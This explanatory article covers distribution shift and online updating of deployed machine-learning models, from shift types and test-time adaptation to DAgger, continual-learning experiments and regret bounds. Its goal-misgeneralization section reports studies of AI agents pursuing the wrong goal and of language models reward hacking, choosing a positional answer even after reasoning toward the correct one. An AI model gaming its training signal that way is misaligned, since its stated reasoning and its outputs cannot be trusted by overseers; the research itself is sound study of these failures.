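# Distribution shift and online supervised updating of deployed AI models

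## What it means for a deployed model to leave its training distribution

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it receives in use. For example, spammers change their wording after a company has built its spam filter, a hospital runs a diagnostic model on patients older than those in the training records, or people ask a language model about events more recent than its training data. The model may then give wrong answers even though it did well in every test before release. The usual remedy is to build a new version from time to time. Another is online updating, in which the developer keeps changing the deployed model's weights (the numbers that turn an input into an output) as new examples with correct answers arrive. The developer does this without retraining the model on all the earlier data.

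### What training does and does not secure

Supervised training works on pairs. Each pair holds an input x, such as an email, and a label y, the correct answer for that input, such as "spam". The model f produces its own answer f(x), and a loss function ℓ(f(x), y) measures how bad that answer is. Training repeats one small operation many times. The software computes the average loss on a batch of pairs, works out for each weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower that average, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. This is a gradient step:

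θ_new = θ_old − η · ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ is the full set of weights, L is the average loss on the batch, ∇L is the slope of that loss with respect to each weight, and η is a small number that sets the step size.

The training distribution, P, is the mix of inputs and correct answers that the pairs came from. Developers want low average loss over all of P, which they estimate by measuring the loss on pairs held back from training. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) describes an early case in which this went wrong. In a handwriting-recognition competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, Census workers wrote the training digits and high-school students wrote the official test digits. Systems with under 1% error on held-back digits from the training distribution did substantially worse on the students' digits.

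A little algebra shows why. Call the distribution in use Q, and write p and q for probabilities under P and Q. If every pair that can occur under Q can also occur under P, then

average loss on Q = average over P of [q(x, y) / p(x, y)] · ℓ(f(x), y)

An input ten times as common in use as in training counts ten times as much toward the average loss in use. Mistakes that barely affected the average loss in training can therefore account for most of it in use. If an input had no chance of occurring under P, the ratio is infinite and the formula fails, because the training loss has no term for that input. The model will still produce an output, which may well be right, but low training loss is not evidence that it is.

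A better algorithm cannot close the gap in general either. Dive into Deep Learning's chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the extreme case, in which the pictures stay the same but the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped. Nobody could detect this change from the pictures alone. Any guarantee therefore requires an assumption about how P and Q are related.

### Three kinds of shift

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer to each input does not, so q(x) ≠ p(x) while q(y | x) = p(y | x). Here p is the training distribution, q is the deployment distribution, and p(y | x) is the probability of label y given input x. An example is a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then used on cartoons. One textbook describes a startup developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the company took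 its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels and many other differences unrelated to the disease, but those differences would not have helped with real patients.

Label shift is a change in how often each label occurs, while the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same: q(y) ≠ p(y), but q(x | y) = p(x | y). Suppose every patient at a clinic has either flu or a cold, and 90% of flu patients have a fever, compared with 20% of cold patients. In September, when 10% of patients have flu, a feverish patient is twice as likely to have a cold as flu (18% of all patients against 9%). In January, when half have flu, a feverish patient is more than four times as likely to have flu as a cold (45% against 10%). A model trained on September's records would predict a cold for a feverish patient, which was the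 best guess in September but no longer is in January.

In concept shift, the correct answer to an input changes while the distribution of inputs stays the same: q(y | x) ≠ p(y | x) and q(x) = p(x). For example, the same soft drink is called "soda" in one region and "pop" in another. For language models, the standard case is a fact that goes out of date. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the correct answer to a question such as who holds an office as a function of time, which changes only when the officeholder does. After that change, the answer that was correct in training is wrong, even though the question is the same.

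Each kind of shift requires different data to correct. For covariate shift, unlabelled inputs from deployment can be enough. The developer trains a second classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones, uses its output to estimate the ratio q(x) / p(x), and retrains the model on the old labelled pairs, weighted by those ratios. This works only where old and new inputs overlap. Label shift has a similar correction, which infers the new label frequencies from the model's predictions and its known error pattern. No similar correction exists for concept shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls it the hardest kind for any learning system and argues that handling it requires a later phase of learning, possibly from new labelled examples. Concept shift is therefore the strongest case for online supervised updating, which supplies those examples.

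Real shifts mix the three kinds, and even the textbook kinds can be hard to tell apart. According to *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), the choice between covariate and label shift depends mostly on whether one assumes that inputs cause labels or that labels cause inputs, as diseases cause symptoms.

### A model that gets worse without changing

One further case needs no new inputs and no new answers. Take a model that errs on 2% of the inputs from group A and 30% of those from group B, and suppose that 95% of the training distribution is group A. Its average error is

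0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 1.9% + 1.5% = 3.4%

Now the product becomes popular with group B, and the mix in use goes to half and half:

0.50 × 2% + 0.50 × 30% = 1% + 15% = 16%

The error has nearly quintupled, although the model's weights have not changed. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists this pattern as sub-population shift, in which the proportions of the groups change but the distribution within each group stays the same.

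The example also suggests why the model is weak on group B. With a 95/5 mix, cutting group A's error by one percentage point lowers the average as much as cutting group B's by nineteen, so training that minimises the average creates little pressure to use capacity on group B. A shift can also make a model look better. If group B had left altogether, measured error would have dropped to 2%, again with no change in the model.

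### Incompetence and the wrong goal

An error rate does not show how a model is failing. On inputs outside its training distribution (off-distribution), a model may become incompetent and give answers that serve no goal, or it may stay competent and pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of the second failure, which is called goal misgeneralization. The systems it studied were trained by reinforcement learning, so they learned from a score for their actions rather than from labels.

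Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the agent starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still dodged and jumped skillfully to the right end but generally ignored the coin. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned identical rewards throughout training, so the reward did not favor the intended goal. In a variant where the agent could pass through the end wall, it did so all 114 times it reached the wall.

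Langosco and colleagues argue that this failure may be the more dangerous one, since a capable agent with a wrong goal can use its capabilities to reach very bad states, while an incompetent agent merely has accidents. In their experiment, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the agent go for it far more reliably. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the failure and found that training with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them everywhere.

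In those results, variety was present from the start of training. Online updating has to add it later, to a model that has already learned a strategy, and the evidence for this case is less encouraging. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, built a language-model counterpart of CoinRun. They used reinforcement learning to train models on 1,266 multiple-choice maths problems in which the correct answer was always option A, then tested them on 135 problems with the options shuffled. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, got roughly 26% right and chose A 99% of the time. The same model trained on shuffled options got about 67% right. Larger Qwen models mostly avoided this failure.

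Some of the affected models could still do the maths. Qwen2.5-3B often wrote out reasoning that led to the correct answer and then picked A anyway. An automated judge found this on 66% of the test problems and a simple check of the final number found it on 19%, so the effect exists but its size is uncertain. Mishra and colleagues then trained the damaged models for 200 more steps on shuffled problems. Some recovered almost fully, but in two of the Qwen2.5-1.5B runs the model still chose A on about 84% of general-knowledge questions, which neither round of training had included. That test had only 50 questions, but it suggests that correcting a model on one kind of input may not correct it on others.

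Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found something similar in a toy setting. They trained 108 agents to seek a coloured shape in a maze, then trained most of them to seek another. They then offered the agents pairs of objects they had not been trained to choose between. A simple ranking of objects, fitted to some of the choices, predicted the preferred object in about 90% of the rest. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal did not share.

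### How quickly models age

*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) is the standard historical reference. It tested four common model types, from linear regression to a small neural network, on 32 datasets covering weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. Each simulated deployment trained a model on one year of data and compared its error some time later with its error when new. Of the 128 model-dataset pairs, 91% degraded. Some declined gradually, while others performed well for a long time and then failed abruptly. On one dataset, for example, a neural network began to degrade after performing well for a year, while a linear model stayed accurate.

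Vela and colleagues show that a change too small to notice in the data can have a large effect on a particular model, so monitoring the data alone is an unreliable way to detect problems. They also conclude that ageing is separate from data drift, because they had picked datasets without abrupt changes, but this seems too strong. A fixed model has a fixed expected error on a fixed distribution, so something in the data must have changed for the models to age.

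*Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) tested how well several language models could predict the answers to over 31,000 questions generated from daily news. Between January 2020 and December 2024, average accuracy fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on true-or-false questions and from 58.3% to 51.7% on multiple choice. The decline began before the models' knowledge cutoffs (the dates at which their training data end) and steepened afterwards in several models. But each month had different questions, and later ones may have been harder.

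Thomas and colleagues removed that weakness in October 2026. They trained a separate small language model on each year of web text from three large collections, tested every model on every year, and subtracted the loss of the model trained on the test year. The excess loss grew smoothly with the number of years between the training and test text. It grew faster when the test text came from after the training year, as it always does in deployment, than when it came from before. The same researchers found mixed results for a large current model, GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in 2026. Its accuracy fell as the data got newer on a test of predicting scientific citations, but rose on a test of questions about the news.

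The direction of the effect is clearer in the narrower case of outdated facts. For *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 questions on points where a medical guideline had changed. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and the outdated one 15% of the time. Accuracy was steadily lower for newer guidelines, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff, perhaps because recent guidelines appear less often in training text. Cutoffs are also imprecise. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found several partial cutoffs within single models, and gaps of months to years between the cutoff dates developers declared and those its tests detected.

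All such figures depend on how the questions are asked. In *Test of Time* (2025), eight leading models showed no decline after their training cutoffs on questions that a language model had written from research papers, but a decline did appear on fill-in-the-blank questions from the same papers. A model therefore has no single rate of decline, and developers have to measure it on the task the model is used for.

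### Four ways to respond

A developer can leave the model frozen, so that its weights do not change until a new version replaces it. Companies have normally deployed large language models this way, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains that the approach is attractive because people use the same model that evaluators tested. But a coding assistant finished in January has no information about a software library released in March, and it repeats a mistake however often its users correct it.

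Releasing a new version updates the weights while keeping training separate from use. The developer gathers fresh data, trains the model, tests it and replaces the deployed version. Training can continue from the existing weights rather than start from scratch. Recent labels seem to be worth paying for. When Thomas and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model to classify software vulnerabilities with a fixed number of labelled examples, taking them all from the latest year instead of from all earlier years raised accuracy on the next year by 2.6 points on average.

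The model can also be given notes and documents to read. A chatbot that recalls a user's name is looking it up in stored text, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out, and its weights have not changed. Such notes are quick to add and easy to delete, but they are only a partial remedy. On Guan and colleagues' medical questions, search tools changed accuracy by between −3% and +14%. In *How often do Answers Change?* (2026), supplied context improved answers to questions whose answers change and often harmed answers to stable ones. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on one small model and found the same tradeoff. Automatically rewritten prompts brought the largest gains on facts that had changed but greatly harmed performance on facts that had not. Methods that changed the weights had other failures, and none did well everywhere.

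Online updating changes a model's weights repeatedly while the model is in service. It differs only in degree from releasing frequent new versions, and a company that retrained every night on the day's labels would be close to the boundary. In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote that this kind of learning had not yet arrived at scale for the most advanced models. The two-group example shows why online updating is appealing. Once labelled examples arrive in the proportions of actual use, group B supplies half of them instead of a twentieth, so a point of error in group B counts as much in the next gradient step as a point in group A.

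## The updating loop, from new input to new weights

Online updating is a loop of seven steps. The developer logs the deployed model's inputs, checks whether their distribution has shifted, chooses some inputs to label, obtains the labels, takes gradient steps, tests the new checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) and deploys it. The loop then repeats with the new version's inputs. The gradient steps are ordinary training, and most of the difficulties specific to online updating arise in the other parts of the loop.

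As an example, an imaginary bank uses a model to approve or block card payments. The input is the record of a payment, and the label is "fraud" or "legitimate".

### Logging inputs and detecting a shift

Logging records the input for each live payment, the model's answer and the version of the model that gave it. Later steps can use only this record. If the bank logs the amount and the shop but not the customer's device, the model can't learn about devices, however many labels the bank collects. Some customers may also refuse to let the bank use their data for training, and the log will then under-represent people like them.

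Detection compares recent inputs with a reference sample from the training distribution and produces an alarm or a measure of distance. One method uses the same old-versus-new classifier that helps to correct covariate shift. If it cannot beat guessing, the two sets look alike. Another method uses the model's own uncertainty. A classifier gives each possible answer c a probability p_c, and the entropy of its prediction is

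H = −Σ p_c log p_c

Entropy is zero when a model gives one answer all the probability and largest when it spreads the probability evenly. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) found in *Tent* that entropy rose with the severity of the blur, noise and other damage added to photographs, so a rise in average entropy can reveal a shift without labels.

None of these methods can detect pure concept shift. Suppose that $50 gift-card purchases make up 1% of the bank's payments both last month and this month, but the share of them that are fraudulent rises from 1% to 30%, with no change in how the payments look. A detector that uses only inputs computes a function of x, and a frozen model's answers and entropies are also functions of x. If the distribution of x stays the same, the distribution of every function of x does too, so the detector will raise alarms only as often as it would have without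 the shift. Real concept shifts often change the inputs a little as well. For example, people ask more questions about an office in the week it changes hands. This may alert the developer that something has happened, but it does not provide the new answer.

With labels, the developer can track the error rate directly. If the model used to err on 5% of payments, the developer can estimate the current rate from a random sample of 400 labelled payments with a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, so a rise to 10% would be obvious. But the gift-card fraud would add only about 0.3 points to the overall error rate, and the sample would contain about four gift-card purchases. To find a narrow shift like this, the developer has to track error separately for many kinds of input, which takes far more labels.

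### Choosing inputs and obtaining labels

Few developers can label everything, so the next step is to choose which logged inputs to label within a budget. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate but can waste labels. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a bank that labels 1,000 random payments a day will find about one fraud a day. The bank can instead label the payments the model is least sure about, which usually improves the model more per label. However, this misses confident mistakes, which concept shift tends to produce because the old answers were correct during training.

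Targeted sampling also distorts the training data. If the developer selects input x with probability s(x), multiplying that input's loss by 1/s(x) restores the proportions of actual use. This is the same kind of correction as the ratio q/p in the previous section, and it fails in the same way when s(x) is zero.

Labels can come from people or from waiting to see what happens. Human labeling is expensive. If a fraud investigator needs ten minutes per payment, labeling 1,000 payments a day takes about 167 hours of work, or 21 full-time investigators. Human labelers also make mistakes, and the model will learn them.

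Waiting for labels to arrive takes little effort but is slow. One task in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* was to read a company's annual report and predict whether its share price would rise over the following 30 days, so the label did not exist until the 30 days were over. A model for this task could take gradient steps every minute and still learn nothing about how the market had responded to the latest month's reports. Using labels to detect distribution shift involves the same delay.

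Delays can also be uneven. Suppose the bank treats a payment as legitimate if nobody has disputed it within a week. Fraud that the cardholder notices in the second week enters the training data labeled as legitimate. If the bank waits two months instead, its labels are more accurate, but its training data is less current.

Finally, some inputs never get a label. When the model blocks a payment, the bank does not find out whether the customer would have disputed it. Legitimate payments that the model blocks therefore never appear as corrections unless the bank investigates them or lets some suspicious payments through. Without either step, s(x) is zero for blocked payments, and reweighting the other labels will not help.

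### Adapting without labels

Given these difficulties, test-time adaptation methods do without labels and change a model during use from the inputs alone. Tent is the standard example. For each batch of inputs, it first recomputes the averages and spreads that the network's normalisation layers use to rescale signals. It then takes a gradient step that lowers the entropy of the model's predictions, changing only those layers' scale and shift settings, which make up less than 1% of the weights. The reasoning is that confident predictions are more often correct, so making the model more confident may make it more accurate.

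Wang and colleagues used this method to cut the error from 40.8% to 14.3% on small photographs with severe artificial damage. Most of the gain came from recomputing the averages, which alone brought the error down to 17.3%. On ImageNet-C, a larger set of damaged photographs, the error was 49.9% with the recomputed averages alone and 44.0% with the full method. A model trained on photographs of house numbers and then used on handwritten digits went from 18.2% error to 8.2% after ten passes through the new images.

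In the opposite direction, from handwritten digits to house numbers, Tent raised the model's error from 71.3% to 79.8%. Two methods that also used the original labelled data reached errors of 45.5% and 38.7%.

The mathematics suggests why. Take a model with two possible answers, and let z be its log-odds for the first, so that p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The slope of the entropy with respect to z is −z·p(1 − p), and a gradient step that lowers the entropy therefore gives

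z_new = z + η · z · p(1 − p)

The update raises z if it is positive and lowers it if it is negative, so the model moves toward whichever answer it already rated more likely. The formula does not include the correct label y. If the model gives a payment a 60% probability of being legitimate, the update therefore raises that probability, even if the payment is a fraud.

Tent avoids the crudest version of this problem because it cannot adjust each prediction separately. All the inputs in a batch share the same few settings, so if most predictions are right, the change that suits them may also correct some of the others. If most are wrong, as they were on the house numbers, the shared change can spread the errors. Because each update starts from the result of the last one, errors can accumulate, according to *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), a survey of the field.

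Later methods are more selective. EATA updates only on inputs for which the model's prediction has entropy below a set threshold, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) lists several successors that do the same. This filter removes uncertain predictions but not confident mistakes. If a model confidently names last year's officeholder, updating on that prediction will make it more confident in the outdated answer. Test-time adaptation can therefore correct for some covariate shifts, such as those caused by a dirty camera lens, but not for a change in the correct answer.

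### Gradient steps, tests and deployment

The training step takes the current weights and a batch of labelled pairs and produces candidate weights. The main risk is changing the weights too much, and the range of safe step sizes can be narrow. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, each round of training used 500 examples and only about 16 gradient steps. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning worked with a step size of 0.000001, but at ten times that size the model collapsed within roughly one round. On tasks with very short answers, models trained with too large a step size gave the most common answer to every input.

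Developers can limit the change by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). The added weights take little storage and are easy to remove. According to Transformer, they suit small updates better than large changes of skill. Even a well-chosen update step may damage abilities that the new data do not exercise, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

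The developer tests the candidate checkpoint to decide whether to deploy it, using at least two kinds of data. Recent labelled examples show whether the update helped, and the simplest way to get a fair measurement is to score the model on each new batch before training on it. Older examples show what the update broke. Neither kind will catch small losses. With 500 test examples and an error rate of about 10%, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points, so a loss of 0.3 points is too small to detect. Thirty nightly updates that each lose 0.3 points add up to a loss of nine points, so the developer should compare each candidate with a checkpoint from months ago as well as with yesterday's.

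Deployment replaces the model in service with the approved checkpoint. If something goes wrong, the developer can restore an earlier checkpoint, but this does not undo the decisions the faulty version made. The bad labels that caused the problem also remain in the log, and the next round of training will cause the same problem again unless the developer finds and removes them.

### DAgger, the classic supervised case

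The loop has a well-understood precursor in imitation learning, where a system learns to act from examples of an expert's actions. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) studied the difficulty that arises when a system's own actions determine its next inputs, a difficulty the bank's model largely avoids. In a driving task, a learner that steers slightly wrong ends up near the edge of the track, where it has no training examples because the expert never went there.

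The cost of this can be large. Suppose that the learner errs with probability ε at each step as long as it stays in situations the expert would reach. The chance that its first mistake comes at step t is then about ε. In the worst case it never recovers and errs at all of the remaining T − t + 1 steps. Adding up these possibilities gives

ε · (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

Ross and colleagues give the bound J(π) ≤ J(π*) + εT², where J is the total cost over T steps, π is the learner and π* is the expert. No better general bound is possible, because in some problems the cost grows with the square of T.

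Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It begins with a learner trained on the expert's own runs and then repeats four steps:

1. Run the current learner and record the situations it reaches.
2. Have the expert label each one with the action the expert would have taken.
3. Add these pairs to all the data collected so far.
4. Retrain the learner on the whole collection.

The labels now cover the learner's own mistakes and the ways to recover from them. After enough rounds, at least one of the resulting learners satisfies

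J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + a constant

Here ε_N is the error of the best single learner on all situations collected over N rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. When the expert can recover quickly, u is small and does not depend on T, and the cost is on the order of εT.

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, εT² is 10 and εT is 0.1, before constants. The actual difference may be less than a hundredfold because the added constant may be much larger than 0.1. The two errors may also differ, since the situations a learner gets into through its mistakes can be harder to label correctly than the expert's own. DAgger helps with mistakes that someone could have recovered from. If a single mistake can ruin everything that follows, u is itself on the order of T and the advantage disappears.

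Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in two video games. In a kart-racing game, they collected about 1,000 labelled images per lap from a human driver. Training on more of the driver's laps did not help, because the laps were nearly identical. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never fell off after fifteen. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could see the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so a learner that copied it often got stuck right beside one, a position absent from its training data. DAgger added such positions to the training data, labelled with the correct action, and the average distance travelled reached about 3,000 out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300. This took 20 rounds of 5,000 labelled situations each. A planning program can easily supply those 100,000 labels, but for most deployed models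 the expert would be a person.

DAgger also keeps every example it collects. If each of 20 rounds adds 1,000 examples and the learner passes once through the whole collection each time, it processes 210,000 examples, compared with 20,000 if it trained only on the new ones. Online updating can in principle avoid this extra computation, because DAgger's proof doesn't require retraining on the full collection. It requires only a learning method whose average regret shrinks to zero, where regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed learner on the same sequence. Some methods that use each batch once and discard it have this property, but the standard proofs assume that the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in the model's weights. This isn't true of large neural networks, so the guarantee does not carry over to them.

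### Two tests on language models

Two studies from 2026 tried versions of the loop on language models. Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, built a system that updates an agent while it is in use. Each finished conversation and its score from an automatic checker go into a replay buffer, a store of recent examples. A separate process repeatedly draws random batches from the buffer, takes gradient steps on a LoRA adapter and loads the result into the running model. It discards a conversation after a set number of updates.

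The agent, a small open model called Qwen3-8B, had to obey complicated rules while another model tried to persuade it to break them. The attacker adapted as the agent improved. The test had 100 scenarios, in five groups of 20. Without any learning, the agent obeyed the rules 27.2% of the time. Placing examples from earlier scenarios in its context, without changing its weights, gave a final rate of 24.1%. Three methods of updating the weights gave 43.9%, 49.0% and 75.2%, and the best of these learned from written feedback as well as scores.

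These final figures include scenarios that the agent had already trained on, but on groups it had not yet reached, the best method still averaged 61.2%, compared with 28.3% for examples in context. With one of the weaker methods, performance improved as Fallah and colleagues kept conversations for up to 25 updates, then collapsed at 50, when much of the buffer came from versions of the model that no longer resembled the current one. The results are encouraging for the updating loop, but the agent learned from scores rather than labels. Fallah and colleagues also measured forgetting only on earlier scenarios of the same task, so their tests could have missed the loss of unrelated abilities.

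*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* made a broader comparison of eight methods, also using Qwen3-8B. It ran the training in stages and tested the model on every stage after each one. Two methods rewrote the model's prompt, two used supervised training, two used reinforcement learning, and two compressed documents or inputs into a form the model could use.

When the stages were unrelated tasks (using software tools, then financial questions, then biology), the prompt-rewriting method GEPA gained almost 40% on finance and lost nearly all of it after the biology stage. SDFT, a form of supervised training that also pulls the model toward its own earlier outputs, was the only method to finish at or above its starting level on all three tasks. This kind of training therefore resists forgetting, at least over three short stages.

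The test on changed facts matters more here because such facts are a concept shift. It used differences between monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026, with 500 changed facts to learn at each stage and a separate set of unchanged facts to preserve. In the first version, SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, where 1 is perfect, which looked like a severe tradeoff. But many of the "changes" were only formatting edits or reordered lists. In a cleaner version that removed these and gave credit for partly correct answers, the damage to unchanged facts disappeared, but so did much of the learning. Neither supervised method improved on the untrained model's score for changed facts, while the two reinforcement-learning methods reached about 0.22 on the last stage, against 0.17 without training.

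This is a poor result for supervised updating, though not a decisive one. The training was very light, and the test questions came from a separate list of 50 changed facts, so a model could have memorised what it was taught and still scored badly. The episode also shows how much depends on labelling, because the automatic labels were noisy enough to make the training method appear to fail.

The ranking changed again on the share-price task, where the labels are accurate but mostly reflect chance. SDFT's accuracy on future years rose from about 50% to about 62%, while GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method that had done best on changed facts, got worse. With only 50 test reports per year, neither change is strong evidence. A final test used chains of actions in an email program, where each action depended on the one before. Supervised training on a stronger model's successful runs raised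 the small model's success rate on three-step chains from zero to 40%, but its success rate on ten-step chains reached only 6.7%.

### Can notes replace changes to the weights?

Updating the weights would be unnecessary if a frozen model could learn by taking notes. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence, a definition that does not require the weights to change.

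*Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues for using notes. After each task, the model writes a few short reminders, which stay in its context (the text it can read at once), and longer documentation, which it can look up when needed. Suppose the context holds a million tokens (pieces of words) and a task takes up half of it. If the model does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of reminders after each, the reminders will fill the other half in 50 days. By then a new version may be available, which can compress the old notes and continue. The essay attributes the weak performance of current systems to models being bad at writing and using notes, and it proposes training this skill directly by rewarding a model when its notes help later copies of itself.

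Sceptics reply that notes store information, whereas expertise consists of new concepts that build on one another. They imagine training a model on text with all linear algebra removed, and then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context. They predict that it would fail on hard questions that the books do not answer directly. The model passes the text through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, and later layers can build only on what earlier layers have computed. To understand eigenvectors, it must first understand matrices and then matrix multiplication. A person who studies for months keeps each concept they learn, but a frozen model has to rebuild all of them from the text every time, in the few dozen steps that its layers allow. On this view, updating the weights is the only practical way to get the result of millions of weight updates.

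One reply is that a model can write down its intermediate conclusions. Information from the last layer then returns to the first as text, so the number of steps has no fixed limit. The model also stores internal representations of everything in its context, and these could partly substitute for changed weights. The sceptics answer that a written conclusion is like another page of a textbook, and that no page could explain eigenvectors in a single pass to a model that doesn't understand matrices. Defenders of notes consider this too strong, because a model could learn through training to write explanations that suit its own early layers, and to try another explanation when one fails.

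A second reply accepts some of the theory but disputes its importance. It holds that pretraining already covers most of the concepts a given job requires, so the model mainly has to learn facts and preferences on the job, and these fit in notes. The next version can supply any new concepts. But that requires changing the weights, and the new version can learn only from data that its developer is allowed to use. Several commenters on *Prosaic Continual Learning* also doubted that notes can convey skill. One observed that a model can learn the rules of chess from its context, but not how to play like a grandmaster.

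The sceptics did not run their experiment, and the evidence so far concerns smaller questions. In the CLaaS results, examples in context did not help at all with a skill that takes practice, which favours weight changes for such skills. Notes did help in the email test, where an automatically edited playbook raised a larger Qwen model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Both studies used fairly small models, which may be worse than leading ones at using notes. For a deployed model, the choice between notes and weight changes probably depends on what has shifted. A new office address should go in a note, while a new style of fraud that takes thousands of examples to recognise is probably better handled by updating the weights.

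### How developers update their models

Leading developers have mostly combined notes with new versions. In *Continual Learning in Transition* (August 2026), Hou, Zhang and colleagues described a pipeline in which developers train a model in several rounds, deploy it and then revise it in successive versions. They warn that each round can erode what earlier rounds achieved. *Prosaic Continual Learning* puts the interval between new models at a few months.

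*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) reported that the most common way to add a large amount of new data was to discard the old network and train a new one on the old and new data together, which could cost millions of dollars for a large language model. However, Hou and colleagues point to experiments in which models with up to 10 billion weights learned new text with almost no loss of performance on the old, as long as a little of the old text was mixed in. Customers can also make their own updates. For example, Google's Vertex AI platform lets them train LoRA adapters for its Gemini models.

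Companies' statements have been more ambitious than their products. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that continual learning might prove easier than it seemed, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Google Research has published designs in which part of the network keeps changing during use. Titans attaches a small memory module that updates its own weights when something surprising happens, while the main model stays frozen. Nested Learning gives a network fast layers that change immediately and slow layers that stay stable. The model built to demonstrate Nested Learning had at most 1.3 billion weights, and the paper's lead author, Ali Behrouz, doubted the method would be enough by itself. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that all such systems still depend on people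 to prepare their training data. The coding tool Cursor has come closest to online updating among commercial products, with a training cycle of about five hours.

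## The argument that updating is enough when single mistakes are cheap

So far, the evidence for online updating of language models consists of a few small experiments. The theoretical case for it comes from online learning, the study of models that update as they make decisions. Its central result is that, on any sequence of examples, a simple updating rule can do almost as well as the best fixed model for that sequence. Paul Christiano, who once ran OpenAI's language-model alignment team, has used this result to argue that distribution shift hardly matters when no single mistake does much harm.

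### Batch and online guarantees

Most machine-learning theory provides batch guarantees. If a developer trains a model on enough examples from a distribution P, the model's average loss on new examples from P will be close to that of the best model in some comparison class, such as all linear classifiers. The guarantee holds only for data from P. Christiano argued in an early essay, *Online guarantees and AI control*, that batch guarantees are therefore almost impossible to apply rigorously in realistic cases, because the data a model sees after training normally have a different distribution.

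An online guarantee has no separate training phase and makes no assumption about where the data come from. At each step t, the learner receives an input, answers it using its current weights θ_t, receives the label and incurs a loss ℓ_t(θ_t). It then updates its weights. After T steps, its regret relative to a fixed set of weights u is

Regret = Σ ℓ_t(θ_t) − Σ ℓ_t(u)

where both sums run over all T steps. An online guarantee is an upper limit on regret that holds for every possible sequence, including one that an opponent designs to make the learner fail. If the limit grows more slowly than T, it forces the average regret per decision down toward zero or below.

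This is possible even if the past carries no information about the future, but only because regret is measured relative to the best fixed model. If the labels are coin flips, the learner will be wrong about half the time, but so will every fixed model. *Adversarial online learning* (Kasy, 2025) gives a version of this result for N competing predictors. The learner averages their predictions, giving more weight to those with lower losses so far. If the losses are convex and lie between 0 and 1, the learner's regret relative to the best predictor over T decisions is at most √(2T ln N). With 1,000 predictors and a million decisions, this bound is about 3,700, or less than 0.004 per decision.

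Kasy then asks whether such a bound should reassure Bertrand Russell's chicken, which a man feeds every day until the day he wrings its neck. A chicken that predicts food every morning for 1,000 days makes only one mistake, on the last day. A low average loss is reassuring only if no single mistake does that much harm.

### Online gradient descent

One obvious way to learn online is to switch, after each label, to the weights that would have done best so far, and sometimes this works well. *Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019) describes a game in which an opponent picks a number between 0 and 1, the player guesses it, and the penalty is the squared error. A player who always guesses the average of the past numbers has a regret of at most 4 + 4 ln T after T rounds, or about 59 after a million, whatever numbers the opponent picks.

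In other cases the same strategy fails completely. Suppose a model has a single weight θ between −1 and 1. Its loss is −0.5θ at the first step and then alternates between θ and −θ. After the first step, the best weight so far is 1, which has a loss of 1 at the next step. The past losses now add up to 0.5θ, so the best weight is −1, which again has a loss of 1. The strategy loses 1 at every step after the first, while a fixed weight of 0 loses nothing. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) has a nearly identical example and attributes the failure to instability.

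Online gradient descent avoids this problem by changing the weights only a little each time:

θ_(t+1) = Π(θ_t − η · g_t)

Here g_t is the gradient of the latest loss at the current weights, and η is the step size. If the step leaves the set of allowed weights, Π moves the result back to the nearest allowed point. This is the ordinary gradient step, applied once to each example as it arrives.

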